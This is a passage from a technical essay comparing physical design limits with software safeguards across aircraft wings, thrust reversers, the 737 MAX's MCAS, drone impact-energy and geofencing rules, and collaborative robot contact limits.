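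In the wing example, the clause sets a minimum strength. The factor for the rest of the flight never falls below 1.0, so the wing must still carry the full 100 units after any single failure. A manufacturer cannot justify a weaker wing by claiming high reliability, even a failure rate of one in a trillion hours. This is the part of 25.302 closest to a design limit, although it sets a minimum for the wing's strength rather than limiting the load on it.

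The FAA's definition of a single failure also includes any set of failures that the manufacturer cannot show to be independent, such as failures with a common cause. If a programming error disables three flight computers that run the same program, that counts as one failure.

### Thrust reversers and Lauda Air 004

A thrust reverser redirects an engine's flow forwards to slow an aircraft on the runway. For reversers meant only for use on the ground, the old section 25.933 required a manufacturer to show that the aircraft could fly on and land safely after a reversal in the air. The 2024 version still allows this, but the manufacturer may instead assume that such a reversal would bring the aircraft down, and show that the reverser system meets section 25.1309(b). Under that paragraph, a *catastrophic* failure condition must be extremely improbable and must not result from a single failure.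 A failure condition is catastrophic if it would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft.

An aircraft that stays flyable with a reverser open is safe whether a short circuit, a software error or an intruder's command opened it. It passes the worst-case command test for that hazard, as long as the pilots and flight controls can respond as needed. With the other option, safety depends on locks and control circuits, which are added protections, and on estimates of how often they fail.

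The change came about because a reverser opened in flight on Lauda Air Flight 004, a Boeing 767, in 1991, killing all 223 people on board. According to the FAA, undetected dirt in a control valve combined with a short circuit to open the reverser. The rule already required aircraft to remain flyable after a reversal in flight, and earlier reversals had suggested that even one at high power would not be catastrophic.

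Like other modern jets, the 767 has wide engines mounted close to the wing and ahead of its leading edge, which reduces drag and leaves enough ground clearance. With engines in this position, reversed flow at high speed and power can disrupt the air over the wing and destroy its lift. The 767 therefore lacked a design limit that people had assumed from experience with earlier aircraft.

The FAA concluded that aircraft with this layout cannot meet the flyability requirement in every phase of flight. A manufacturer could meet it by moving the engines or leaving out the reversers, but this would increase drag or weight, or reduce stopping power. Since 1994, the FAA has accepted the reliability option case by case. It has also accepted combinations of the two, in which the manufacturer shows that the aircraft is flyable in some conditions and relies on the locks in the rest. The FAA's advisers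 judged that redundant locks, together with stricter design and maintenance assessments, could make an aircraft as safe as the old rule intended.

Section 25.1309 now treats pairs of failures like the valve and the short circuit more strictly. If two failures together would be catastrophic and either could stay hidden for more than one flight, the manufacturer must show that adding more fault tolerance is impractical. For any given active failure, the hidden failures that could combine with it must also have a total probability of no more than 1 in 1,000.

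Suppose a valve becomes contaminated once in 100,000 hours and mechanics inspect it every 1,000 hours. The average chance that it is contaminated is then 10⁻⁵ × 1,000 / 2, or 1 in 200, which is five times the required level. Inspecting every 200 hours lowers the chance to the required 1 in 1,000. If the short circuit occurs once in a million hours, the two coincide once in a billion hours. The airline has to keep up these inspections for as long as it flies the aircraft.

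One consulting firm objected to the reliability option, citing three reversals in flight within a year. The FAA replied that none was an actual reversal. Each involved either a false warning or a failed primary lock, and in the lock failures the door moved slightly before the secondary lock held it. Those failures are good evidence for a second lock, but they also show that primary locks fail in service.

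In June 2023, after comments closed, a reverser opened in flight on a FedEx MD-11. The MD-11's reversers predated the reliability option, although the manufacturer later justified them with a mixture of reliability and flyability arguments. A single event cannot establish whether the newer systems are reliable enough. But this one shows why the flyability option is worth keeping wherever an aircraft can meet it, because it still protects the aircraft when a reliability estimate turns out to be wrong.

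### A learned load-alleviation function

Suppose a manufacturer trains a neural network to move the ailerons because it reduces the load on the wing better than a conventional program. To save weight, the manufacturer needs a value for P. The FAA's definition of a failure condition includes the effects of mistakes in design or implementation, so a wrong output counts even if every computer is working properly. Installing three copies of the network would not help, because they would all make the same mistake in the same gust.

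For systems that run conventional flight software, the estimated failure rate is usually based on the hardware alone, because programming errors are systematic and have no established rate. Aviation authorities have begun to write guidance on machine learning, but training a model carefully does not establish a failure rate for it either.

Testing could support only a modest claim. By the 3/n rule used earlier, a P of 10⁻⁸ requires 300 million hours without a failure, which a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year would take a century to fly. A 10 per cent relief, with one hour in the failed condition, would require 4.8 million hours, or about 19 months for the same fleet. That might be feasible if the manufacturer first built the aircraft with full-strength wings and reduced the strength only on a later model that used the same network without retraining.

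A low average failure rate might also be misleading, because the curves depend on failures and severe loads being independent. If a limit load occurs once in 100,000 hours and a conventional system fails at random once in 100 million hours, the chance of a limit load in the hour after a failure is 1 in 100,000, so the two coincide once in 10 trillion hours. If the network instead fails only in 1 of every 1,000 limit gusts, perhaps because its training data contained few of them, it also fails once in 100 million hours, but every failure coincides with a limit load.

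The check at the moment of failure would not catch this, because it starts from level flight. The conditions for the Falcon 6X warned that an aircraft with load alleviation might need further studies using other descriptions of gusts. The FAA left the corresponding paragraph of Appendix K out of the 2024 rule because it considered the paragraph too general. That paragraph would be worth restoring for a learned function.

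The rule requires the full factor of 1.5 whenever the failure rate P exceeds 1 in 1,000 per hour, however quickly the system recovers. A network that gave a wrong output for one second every 100 hours would therefore need the full 1.5, even though its Q would be only 2.8 × 10⁻⁶ and the curve alone would allow 1.43.

The rule does not cover cases where nobody can give a credible P. Elsewhere in the code, the FAA has dealt with similar problems by asking what happens after the failure. Manufacturers could rarely show that a jammed flight control was extremely improbable, and the FAA considers numerical probabilities impractical for jams. It therefore tells them to assume a jam at any position the control normally reaches and show that the aircraft can still land safely. For brakes, it does not let a single failure more than double the stopping distance.

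Under the same approach, the manufacturer would assume that the network fails and use the full factor of 1.5. If the worst a failure could do was leave the load unreduced, the wing would need 150 units, as if there were no alleviation. The manufacturer could still use the network to make the ride smoother or reduce fatigue, but not to reduce the strength required for a severe load.

But the network could also move the ailerons the wrong way. Suppose they can add 25 units to the load on the wing as well as take 25 off. A limit manoeuvre could then put 125 units on the wing, and the 112.5-unit wing would break. To keep the full factor of 1.5 in that case, the wing would have to hold 187.5 units, a quarter more than a wing with no alleviation has to hold.

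The manufacturer could avoid that penalty by limiting the network to controlling spoilers, panels on top of the wing that open only upwards and reduce lift when open. The network's worst command in a pull-up would then be to leave them closed, and the requirement would return to 150 units. Engineers would still have to check downward gusts, in which opening the spoilers adds to the load.

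## The Boeing 737 MAX: how far a software function could move the tail

Boeing used software on the 737 MAX to compensate for a shortcoming in how the aircraft handled, much as load alleviation software compensates for missing structural strength. The software, called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), could move a tail surface powerful enough to force the nose down even while the pilot pulled back on the controls. During development, Boeing greatly increased how far MCAS could move that surface but did not update the safety analysis to match.

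### The engines and the control column

The MAX belongs to a family of aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967. Its engines are larger than those of its predecessor, the 737 NG, and Boeing mounted them higher and further forward. The FAA (2020) explains in the summary of its review of the MAX that the new engines made the control column feel too light in a few unusual conditions, such as tight turns and the approach to a stall. In these conditions the aircraft flies at a high *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the air, and the engine housings produce lift ahead of the centre of gravity. This lift tends to raise the nose further, so the pilot doesn't have to pull as hard as the FAA's rules require.

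Designers can correct such a tendency by changing the aircraft's shape. A larger tail makes an aircraft more stable, and small strips or fins on the wing change how it stalls. Neither needs a sensor or a computer. But a larger tail adds weight and drag on every flight, and a wing change that helps near a stall may do little in a fast turn. Boeing chose software instead. In November 2020 the FAA wrote that Boeing had presented no comparable replacement, so the MAX still needed MCAS.

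MCAS moves the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Pilots and the autopilot normally use the stabiliser for *trim*, setting it so that the aircraft holds its pitch without anyone pushing or pulling on the column. The column moves the elevators, smaller hinged panels along the stabiliser's rear edge. With the autopilot off and the flaps retracted, MCAS tilts the stabiliser to push the nose down once the angle of attack passes a threshold, which makes the column feel heavier. When the angle of attack drops, MCAS moves the stabiliser back.

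Using the stabiliser this way meant overriding an existing protection. The 737 has a switch that interrupts automatic trim when the pilot pulls the column against the trim. MCAS has to work while the pilot is pulling, so its software bypasses the switch.

### From 0.6 degrees to 2.5

Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed, and had already used a version on a military tanker based on the 767. The first 737 version is usually said to have been limited to about 0.6 degrees of stabiliser movement. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), written by a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, reports that Boeing extended MCAS after flight tests showed unacceptable stall behaviour at low speed. The stabiliser has less effect at low speed, so MCAS had to move it further, by up to 2.5 degrees.

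MCAS turns the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees a second, so it takes about two seconds to move it 0.6 degrees and more than nine to move it 2.5 degrees. Boeing assumed that a pilot would respond to a false activation within four seconds, during which the stabiliser would move just over 1 degree. A limit of 0.6 degrees would therefore have ended the movement before Boeing expected the pilot to react, whereas under the 2.5-degree limit, the pilot's reaction time determined how far the stabiliser went.

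MCAS could also activate repeatedly, and its 2.5-degree limit applied to each activation, with no limit on the total. A pilot could use the trim switches on the control wheel to undo the movement, but releasing them reset MCAS. Five seconds later, if the sensor still showed a high angle of attack, MCAS moved the stabiliser again from wherever it was. With the flaps up, the pilot's switches move the stabiliser at only 0.2 degrees a second, which is slower than MCAS. If MCAS adds 2.5 degrees, the pilot trims back for three seconds, and MCAS activates again five seconds after that, the stabiliser is 4.4 degrees from where it started about 27 seconds after the first movement began.

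*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) discusses what Nancy Leveson calls the "curse of flexibility". Software has no physical constraints, so designs become more complex until the main limit is what people can understand. Boeing extended MCAS by adding values to a table. If a mechanical part had limited how far MCAS could move the tail, somebody would have had to design, make and test a new part, and the change would have been harder to overlook.

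### Why the stabiliser's travel could not be the limit

The stabiliser has mechanical stops, but ordinary trimming needs the range between them. The right setting depends on speed, flap position and where the passengers, cargo and fuel are. A slow, nose-heavy aircraft needs the stabiliser near one end of its range, and a fast, tail-heavy one needs it near the other. A stop that kept MCAS from pushing the nose down too far would also keep pilots from trimming the aircraft on some normal flights.

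Another problem with a fixed stop is that it would limit the stabiliser's position, whereas the danger depends on how far the stabiliser is from the position that balances the aircraft at that moment. A setting that is correct in a fast cruise can therefore be dangerous just after take-off.

Boeing could in principle have given MCAS its own short-stroke actuator that added its movement to the pilot's trim. Many helicopters have stability systems of this kind, in which a fault can move the controls through only a small part of their range. An actuator with 2.5 degrees of travel could not have added another 2.5 degrees after the first. This design would have limited MCAS but not the main trim motor, and it would have added to the tail another mechanism that could jam.

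### How Boeing classed the failure

Boeing's safety analysis treated a false activation of MCAS as *hazardous*, one step below catastrophic. Under the FAA's system reliability rule, that meant a probability of no more than 1 in 10 million per flight hour. To reach this figure, Boeing took credit for a 1-in-1,000 chance that the aircraft would be in the relevant part of its flight envelope. The system itself then had to achieve only

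10⁻⁷ / 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁴,

or one failure in 10,000 flight hours. The Joint Authorities Technical Review objected that the 1-in-1,000 figure came from guidance for choosing flight tests. The credit is also valid only if a false activation is much less dangerous in the rest of the envelope. MCAS relied on one angle-of-attack sensor at a time, although the aircraft has two, and a faulty sensor can show a high angle in ordinary flight.

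The four-second response time came from FAA guidance for test pilots, which allows one second to recognise a failure and three to react. The team found no studies to support those numbers, and cited a NASA study in which airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected the event. Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* describes an internal Boeing email from November 2012 about a simulator session in which Boeing pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to a false activation. In that time MCAS, as later certified, could complete a full 2.5-degree movement.

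A false angle-of-attack reading also sets off other alarms, which can distract the crew from the moving stabiliser. Aerospace America reports that Boeing had not tested how pilots responded to all the alerts together. After the accidents, the chairman of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) said the two crews' reactions had not matched the assumptions behind the design.

Boeing had several reasons for not redoing the analysis when it extended MCAS, and each seemed sound if taken alone:

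- Boeing regarded high speed as the critical case, so it saw no need to revise the analysis when it added low-speed values. The safety assessment stopped at revision C of the software requirements, but the FAA certified the aircraft with revision E.
- Boeing judged repeated activations to be no worse than one, because it assumed the crew would restore the trim after each.
- For sensor failures, Boeing's engineers had analysed the worst combination, in which one sensor fails and the other gives a false reading. They already counted that as catastrophic, so they did not update the analysis for MCAS. They never evaluated a false reading from one sensor alone.

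The FAA was poorly placed to notice this. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the description of MCAS was scattered across several documents, some of which Boeing had not updated for low speeds. The FAA had also delegated the review of MCAS safety documents to Boeing employees acting on its behalf, which is common in aviation. The review team believed that closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

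Boeing also played down the function. Fierce Electronics' *Boeing allowed “culture of concealment” in 737 MAX design, report says* reports the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's finding that in 2013 Boeing employees described MCAS as an addition to an existing trim function, to avoid closer scrutiny and extra pilot training. AirInsight quotes the committee's finding that, hours after approval of the 2016 redesign, Boeing sought and obtained the FAA's agreement to remove MCAS from the crew's operating manual.

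### The two accidents

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed shortly after taking off from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. A repair shop had miscalibrated one of the aircraft's angle-of-attack sensors, which led MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. On the aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had faced the same problem, switched off the stabiliser motor and landed safely. The FAA concluded that an average crew could handle the failure, and in November it ordered an interim change to the pilots' procedure.

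On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed shortly after taking off from Addis Ababa. All 157 people on board died, which brought the death toll from the two MAX crashes to 346. Three days later the FAA grounded the MAX.

Switching off the stabiliser motor protects the aircraft only if the pilots do it early or restore the trim first. Once the motor is off, they have to move the stabiliser with a hand wheel, and the force required grows with airspeed and with how far the stabiliser is out of position.

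### The corrections of 2020

The FAA cleared the MAX to fly again on 18 November 2020. Boeing's revised software compares the two angle-of-attack sensors. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, MCAS switches off for the rest of the flight, along with Speed Trim, the older function that it is part of. This is an acceptable safe state because pilots can still fly the aircraft without MCAS, and the controls feel too light only in rare conditions. The FAA reports that tests confirmed acceptable stall behaviour with and without MCAS.

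If the aircraft detects an electrical fault in one sensor, MCAS skips the comparison and continues with the other sensor. The FAA accepts this because it considers a second, independent failure on the same flight extremely improbable.

MCAS can now activate only once each time the angle of attack rises past the threshold. The pilot's trim switches interrupt the tail's movement but no longer reset MCAS. If the pilot releases them while the angle is still rising, MCAS can resume, but only up to the original total. Boeing kept the larger limit, so that total can still be as much as 2.5 degrees.

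Boeing also capped the combined effect of repeated activations. The software stores the stabiliser's position when MCAS first activates, and switches off MCAS and Speed Trim if the stabiliser later moves too far from it. Boeing chose the distance so that the pilot can always hold the aircraft level using only the column, without touching the trim switches or turning off the motor. The FAA does not expect the cap to take effect, because the other changes should stop a false activation first.

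During the wider review, Boeing and the FAA found an extremely unlikely fault inside a flight control computer that could also move the stabiliser the wrong way. A pilot would have had to counter it quickly. Each of the two computers now checks the other's trim commands and takes over if they have been wrong for a total of one second. At the rate MCAS moves the stabiliser, it travels 0.27 degrees in that time.

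### Whether the cap is a design limit

The cap can reasonably be called a design limit. Boeing based it on a comparison of the force from the displaced stabiliser with the opposing force available from the elevators. It works even if both sensors are wrong in the same way, and the crew does not have to diagnose anything. The pilot can hold the nose up by pulling, however often MCAS commands it down. If only MCAS commands are considered, the worst one has a tolerable result. The cap also moves with the trim, which no fixed stop could do.

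But the worst-case command test covers everything the hardware will carry out, and only software stops the motor from driving the stabiliser well past the cap. The computer fault that the review uncovered could have moved the stabiliser without any command from MCAS, so Boeing also needed the cross-check. The cap also depends on the stored reference position, which the software resets after a minute on autopilot or five minutes of manual flight at a low angle of attack. And a later software version could raise the cap as easily as an earlier one raised MCAS's authority.

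The cap is therefore an added protection, though a well-chosen one. The old limit held each MCAS activation to 2.5 degrees but did not ensure that the pilot could counteract the total movement. The new limit is based on how much movement the pilot can counteract. A manufacturer that wanted a limit software could not change could use the same reasoning to set how far a separate actuator can physically travel.

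The cross-check can catch a broken chip in one computer, but probably not a mistake in a specification that both computers follow. The cap has the same weakness. The pilot can still cut power to the motor, which no software error can prevent. This is the most independent protection in the system, but it works only if the pilot acts in time.

### The 2020 certification law

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires manufacturers of large airliners to give the FAA the design details and failure modes of any system that operates the flight controls without a command from the crew. They must also disclose any handling quality that meets the rules only with the help of software, and both requirements apply to MCAS.

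The Act also requires the FAA to set milestones during development at which it checks whether changes to a system have made it novel or unusual. Flight manuals must describe systems that act without the crew's command. Before the FAA lets a manufacturer's employees approve a critical design feature, it must review the assumptions about how pilots will respond. Under these rules, Boeing would have had to explain the low-speed version of MCAS and defend its assumption that pilots would respond in four seconds.

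The Act does not limit how much authority software may have or require a physical limit where one is possible. Its benefit depends on whether the FAA has enough people to examine what manufacturers disclose. In 2019, the Joint Authorities Technical Review counted 24 engineers in the FAA office that oversaw Boeing and about 1,500 people in the Boeing organisation that did certification work on the FAA's behalf.

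Implementing the Act has taken years. In 2024, the FAA extended its requirement for formal safety management systems to aircraft manufacturers, as the Act had directed. Congress softened another provision, which would have barred the FAA from certifying airliners without a modern crew-alerting system after December 2022. Two versions of the MAX were still awaiting approval, so Congress lifted the deadline for them and instead required Boeing to add a third source of angle-of-attack data, eventually across the MAX fleet. Software cannot determine which of two disagreeing sensors is right, but it can usually identify the faulty one by comparing both with a third source.

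## Small drones: weight and impact energy against geofencing

The 737 MAX needed a stabiliser powerful enough to crash it, because a weaker one could not have trimmed the aircraft on every flight. A drone that carries only a small camera needs far less mass and power. If it is light enough, it may do little harm even if it falls on someone's head, so American and European rules place fewer requirements on its operator. But low weight does not keep a drone away from an airport, and manufacturers have mostly relied on software to do that.

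### Weight and energy classes

The FAA's *Operation of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems Over People* (2021) sets four categories for drones under 55 pounds (25 kg) that fly over people who are not taking part in the flight. A Category 1 drone may weigh at most 0.55 pounds (250 g) with everything attached, which the pilot can check on a kitchen scale. For Categories 2 and 3, an applicant, usually the manufacturer, must show that a collision would injure a person less severely than a rigid object transferring 11 foot-pounds of energy for Category 2 or 25 for Category 3. The FAA took those figures from safety standards for debris from missile tests and rocket launches.

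After commenters complained that its proposal ignored reliability, the FAA added Category 4 for drones with an airworthiness certificate, its usual way of judging whether an aircraft is reliable enough. In Categories 2 and 3, the FAA gives no credit for collision avoidance or audible alarms, because they make a hit less likely but no less severe. As with thrust reversers, manufacturers can therefore show either that a failure does tolerable harm or that it is rare.

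The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/945* (2019) sets the design requirements for drones. The lightest class, C0, is for drones under 250 g (Taylor Wessing, 2019). For the next class, C1, EASA says a drone must either weigh less than 900 g or transmit less than 80 joules to a human head when it strikes at *terminal velocity*, the steady speed a falling object reaches when air resistance balances its weight. A 2019 draft from the Council of the European Union also limits C1 drones to 19 metres per second in level flight.

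| Class | Limit on mass or injury | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| US Category 1 | 250 g | No exposed rotors that would cut skin |
| US Category 2 | Injury from 11 ft-lb (15 J) | Same |
| US Category 3 | Injury from 25 ft-lb (34 J) | Same, and no flights over crowds |
| US Category 4 | None fixed | Airworthiness certificate |
| EU C0 | Under 250 g | Further design rules |
| EU C1 | Under 900 g, or under 80 J to the head | 19 m/s in level flight |

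### Striking energy and transferred energy

A 250 g drone flying at 19 m/s has a kinetic energy of

½mv² = ½ × 0.25 × 19² = 45 J.

A Category 1 drone may fly over people at that speed, even though 45 J is three times the Category 2 figure and a third more than the Category 3 figure. The comparison is misleading because 45 J is the energy the drone carries into the collision, while the American figures refer to the energy a rigid object transfers to the person. A drone transfers only part of its energy, because some goes into bending and breaking its plastic arms and some stays with the drone as it glances off.

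A flexible drone also spreads the impact over a longer distance. Suppose an object hits a stationary head with 45 J of kinetic energy. If it stops within 5 mm, the average force is 45/0.005, or 9,000 newtons. If its arms fold so that it stops over 5 cm, the average force is 900 newtons.

The best evidence comes from ASSURE, an FAA-sponsored research alliance. Between 2015 and 2019, its researchers ran more than 500 impact tests and simulations with 16 kinds of drone, using crash-test dummies and later human cadavers. From their data, the FAA calculated that a DJI Phantom 3 could strike a person with 130 foot-pounds (176 J) of energy and cause no worse a head injury than a rigid object with 11 foot-pounds. For the 25 foot-pound limit, the equivalent drone energy was 220 foot-pounds. But the 130 foot-pound figure holds for one orientation of the drone, and the researchers found that small changes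 in orientation or point of impact greatly changed the energy transferred, so the ratio of about 12 between the drone and the rigid object is not constant.

The FAA also offers a test that needs no dummies. The applicant calculates the drone's greatest kinetic energy, in level flight and in free fall, and assumes that all of it reaches the person hit. At 19 m/s, a drone could weigh no more than 83 g to meet the Category 2 limit. A drone just over 250 g would have to stay below 11 m/s and could not fly much higher than 6 m, because a longer fall would give it more than 15 J. ASSURE objected that no drone with a commercially useful payload could pass. The FAA accepted that its method was limited and expected industry to develop better tests.

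Category 1 has the opposite weakness, since it requires no impact test. Boeing suggested adding an energy limit of 10 foot-pounds. The FAA declined, because pilots could no longer have checked compliance just by weighing the drone. Relying on weight alone is reasonable for the plastic drones now on sale, but a stiff, compact drone of 250 g would transfer more energy and still qualify. The FAA expects lighter and stiffer materials, and gave that as one reason for Category 1's ban on rotors that cut skin.

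American and European regulators still disagree about how much transferred energy is acceptable. EASA told the FAA that the American limits were too conservative and recommended 80 J, compared with the FAA's 34 J for Category 3. The FAA replied that European C1 drones must also meet requirements for structure, navigation and data links. Those requirements mostly make a collision less likely, so the European limit depends partly on the drone's reliability, which the FAA leaves to Category 4.

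### Free fall, dives and firmware

Mass is a design limit because no command can make a drone heavier. The owner can still add weight by fitting a bigger battery or taping something to the drone, so the FAA's weight limit applies from take-off to landing. On many drones, however, the firmware holds top speed below what the motors could reach. If an update raised the top speed from 19 to 30 m/s, the kinetic energy of a 250 g drone would rise from 45 to 113 J.

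A speed limit in firmware also does nothing once the motors have stopped. In a long fall, the drone's energy approaches

E = m²g/(ρA),

where g is the acceleration of gravity, ρ the density of air (about 1.2 kg/m³) and A the drone's *drag area*, its frontal area multiplied by a factor for its shape. With a drag area of 0.01 m², a 250 g drone falls at up to 20 m/s and strikes with 51 J. It passes 19 m/s after falling about 45 m, well within the usual American ceiling of 400 feet (120 m). Because energy grows with the square of mass, a drone with the same drag area and twice the mass would strike with four times the energy.

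The worst command is a powered dive. If the rotors can push down with r times the drone's weight, the maximum energy is (1 + r) times the free-fall value. For r = 2, the 250 g drone would reach 35 m/s and 153 J. This estimate is high because real rotors lose thrust at such speeds, but it is an upper limit whatever the software does. A 900 g drone with three times the drag area would strike with 221 J in free fall and up to 662 J in a powered dive. The 250 g limit therefore caps the energy if the motors are small, but only an impact test can show whether the resulting injury is tolerable.

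In Categories 2 and 3, the FAA lets manufacturers use software to stay within the injury limit. One commenter suggested rating the same drone as Category 2 up to 50 feet and Category 3 up to 80, and the FAA said it would consider a feature that capped the altitude this way. A lower ceiling does make the fall shorter, but the FAA's *Part 107* (2025) requires only that the pilot "cannot inadvertently switch" between modes and sets no reliability target for the code that enforces the ceiling. For an airliner wing, the structural benefit the FAA allows for software depends on how often that software fails. A drone that qualifies only in a restricted mode should get at least a simple version of the same check.

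Parachutes raise a similar problem. A parachute that slowed a drone to 5 m/s would bring a 1.2 kg model within the Category 2 limit, even if all its energy reached the person. The FAA accepts parachutes if the applicant uses an approved test that accounts for them. But two companies, ParaZero and Indemnis, warned that few drones would meet the limits even with a parachute, and the head of a fire department's drone programme objected that crews cannot test one before a flight. A parachute also needs height to open. Propeller guards are simpler and always in place, although some pilots complained that they make drones harder to fly.

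None of this protects other aircraft. If a plane at 70 m/s hits a hovering 250 g drone, the energy relative to the plane is about 610 J, nearly 14 times as much as in the 19 m/s example. The plane supplies nearly all the speed, so limiting the drone's speed hardly helps.

### Geofencing and DJI's change of January 2025

*Geofencing* is software that keeps drones out of places where they could cause this kind of damage. The drone calculates its position from satellite signals and compares it with a stored map of forbidden areas. The software prevents the motors from starting inside a forbidden area and stops the drone at the edge if it approaches one in flight. This fails if the map is out of date, the satellite position is wrong, or someone modifies the firmware. Geofencing is an added protection because the motors can still carry the drone into a forbidden area.

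DJI, the largest maker of civilian drones, introduced geofencing in 2013, according to Unmanned Airspace. Videomaker's *DJI removes geofencing No Fly Zones* lists airports, power plants, government buildings such as the White House, and temporary wildfire restrictions among the areas it covered. On 13 January 2025, DJI turned its enforced no-fly zones in the United States into "Enhanced Warning Zones". DroneDJ's *No more automatic No-Fly Zones* (2025) reports that operators now receive an alert in these zones, but the drone no longer stops automatically.

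DJI (2025) said the new maps used official FAA data, that it had made similar changes in the European Union the year before, and that the update fitted the FAA's aims for Remote ID. Remote ID is a radio signal that broadcasts a drone's identity and position, which can help police find the operator. DJI also argued that regulators hold the operator responsible for where a drone flies. An enforced geofence can hinder people who have permission to fly, such as a crew inspecting a power plant.

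DJI added that the system had always been "an educational - not an enforcement - tool", which is hard to reconcile with zones where the drone would not fly. The Droning Company's *DJI Removes No-Fly Zones* (2025) objected that pilots can bypass the new warnings, and cited a recent collision between an unauthorised DJI drone and a firefighting aircraft as a reason to doubt that all pilots follow the rules. One collision in the same month as the change is too little evidence to judge the change's effect. It does show that some pilots fly where they should not, and warnings are least effective against those pilots.

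### Larger drones: containment and tethers

Drones that spray crops or carry parcels are too heavy to meet any of the energy limits. A 10 kg drone at 25 m/s carries 3,125 J, over 200 times the Category 2 limit. Many authorities assess such flights with the *Specific Operations Risk Assessment* (SORA). JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities, developed SORA, and the European Commission adopted it. The assessor starts with the ground risk, which rises with the drone's size and speed and with the number of people below. Measures such as keeping people out of the area can lower this risk.

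The next concern is *containment*, which means keeping the drone inside the area the operator has assessed. The requirements get stricter as the number of people in the neighbouring area increases. A flight over an empty field next to a stadium therefore needs better evidence of containment than the same flight surrounded by farmland.

Suppose the 10 kg drone has enough charge for 20 minutes. If its autopilot fails and the drone flies straight on at 25 m/s, it can travel 30 km. The operator might install a separate radio receiver that cuts the motors on command. From a height of 100 m, the drone would then fall for 4.5 seconds and land up to 113 m further on. If the operator takes three seconds to react, that adds 75 m, so the field needs an empty margin of about 190 m, and more in a tailwind. The drone could hit the ground with nearly 13,000 J, so cutting the power is safe here only because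 nobody is underneath. The receiver has to be independent of the autopilot, and a geofence that did the same job would have to be as well.

A tether is less vulnerable than either. A 50 m line keeps the drone within 50 m of its anchor, whatever the software commands. But the line must withstand a sudden stop as well as a steady pull. If the drone in the example reaches the end at full speed and the line stretches evenly by 2 m to stop it, the force peaks at 2 × 3,125/2, or about 3,100 newtons. If the line were already taut, the same drone would pull with less than 200 newtons at a thrust of twice its weight.

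The tether is still a passive protection, because someone has to attach it and it can snap. It comes closer to a design limit if the cable also powers the drone and the drone has no battery, because a drone that breaks free then loses power and falls nearby. Tethers suit cameras and radio relays that stay above one spot, but they rule out deliveries.

### The US Part 108 rule

The FAA's proposed Part 108, published on 7 August 2025, would allow routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight, which now generally need individual waivers. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* describes it as a separate route alongside Part 107, the existing rule for small drones. The FAA missed the deadline that an executive order set for the final rule, which DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025) gives as 2 April 2026. The 2024 aviation act set a later deadline of 7 December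 2026. On 3 December, Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reported that the final text had been under White House review since July.

Low impact energy can do little to protect people from the delivery and long inspection flights that Part 108 is meant to allow. A 5 kg drone with a 2 kg parcel has about 2,200 J of kinetic energy at 25 m/s. In January 2026, the FAA reopened public comment on right of way, electronic position signals, and how drones detect and avoid other aircraft, all of which concern automated functions. Under the proposal, a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position would in some circumstances have to give way to a drone. Ryan lists exceptions near airports, in the busiest controlled airspace, and over the most densely populated areas.

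The proposal's rationale is that a drone can more easily avoid an aircraft that broadcasts its position. But the proposal leaves the pilot of an aircraft that isn't broadcasting to spot a small, fast drone. If the pilot sees the drone at 500 m and the two approach each other at 95 m/s, the pilot has about five seconds to react. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, has since found gaps in the FAA's planning for collision avoidance between drones and crewed aircraft.

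## Robot arms that work beside people

A delivery drone has to detect other aircraft because it is too heavy to hit one harmlessly. A factory that removes the fence around a robot arm can also use sensors to prevent collisions, or it can make collisions harmless. With *speed and separation monitoring*, sensors measure how close people are, and the arm slows or stops before it can hit them. With *power and force limiting*, the arm may touch people, but not hard enough to injure them.

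An arm that relies on gentle contact usually moves slowly all the time, even when the nearest person is across the room. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) describes systems that switch between the two methods according to distance. This recovers some of the lost speed but makes them depend on the sensors again.

### The contact model of ISO/TS 15066

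ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016, sets limits on how hard a robot arm may touch each part of the body. Researchers at the University of Mainz supplied much of the data by pressing a probe against 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recording when it began to hurt. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) notes that pain starts at lower loads than injury, so a pain limit leaves a margin before injury. Data on mild injuries are scarce because most injury research has used cadavers, crash-test dummies and accident reconstructions.

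To turn a permitted force into a permitted speed, the specification treats the robot and the body part as two masses with a spring between them. A robot of effective mass m_R approaches at speed v, a body part of mass m_H is at rest, and the spring has the stiffness k of the body tissue. The spring shortens until both masses move at the same speed, which by conservation of momentum is m_R v/(m_R + m_H). By then the pair has lost kinetic energy of

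½μv², where μ = m_R m_H/(m_R + m_H).

That energy is now in the spring, which stores F²/2k when it pushes with force F. Setting F to the permitted value F_max gives the highest safe speed:

v_max = F_max/√(μk).

It makes no difference whether the arm then bounces off or stays in contact, because the force has already peaked.

Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi (2023), in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066*, reproduce the specification's values. For the chest they are 140 N, 25 N/mm and 40 kg. The force doubles to 280 N for contact that lasts less than half a second, as it does for every body part except the head. The specification estimates the robot's effective mass as half the mass of its moving parts plus its load. An arm with 20 kg of moving parts and a 5 kg load therefore counts as 15 kg, μ is 10.9 kg, and

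v_max = 280/√(10.9 × 25,000) = 0.54 m/s.

At that speed the arm carries 2.2 J, of which 1.6 J goes into compressing the chest. The 1.6 J is about a tenth of the energy in the FAA's Category 2 limit for drones, but that limit concerns injury, whereas the robot limits aim to prevent pain.

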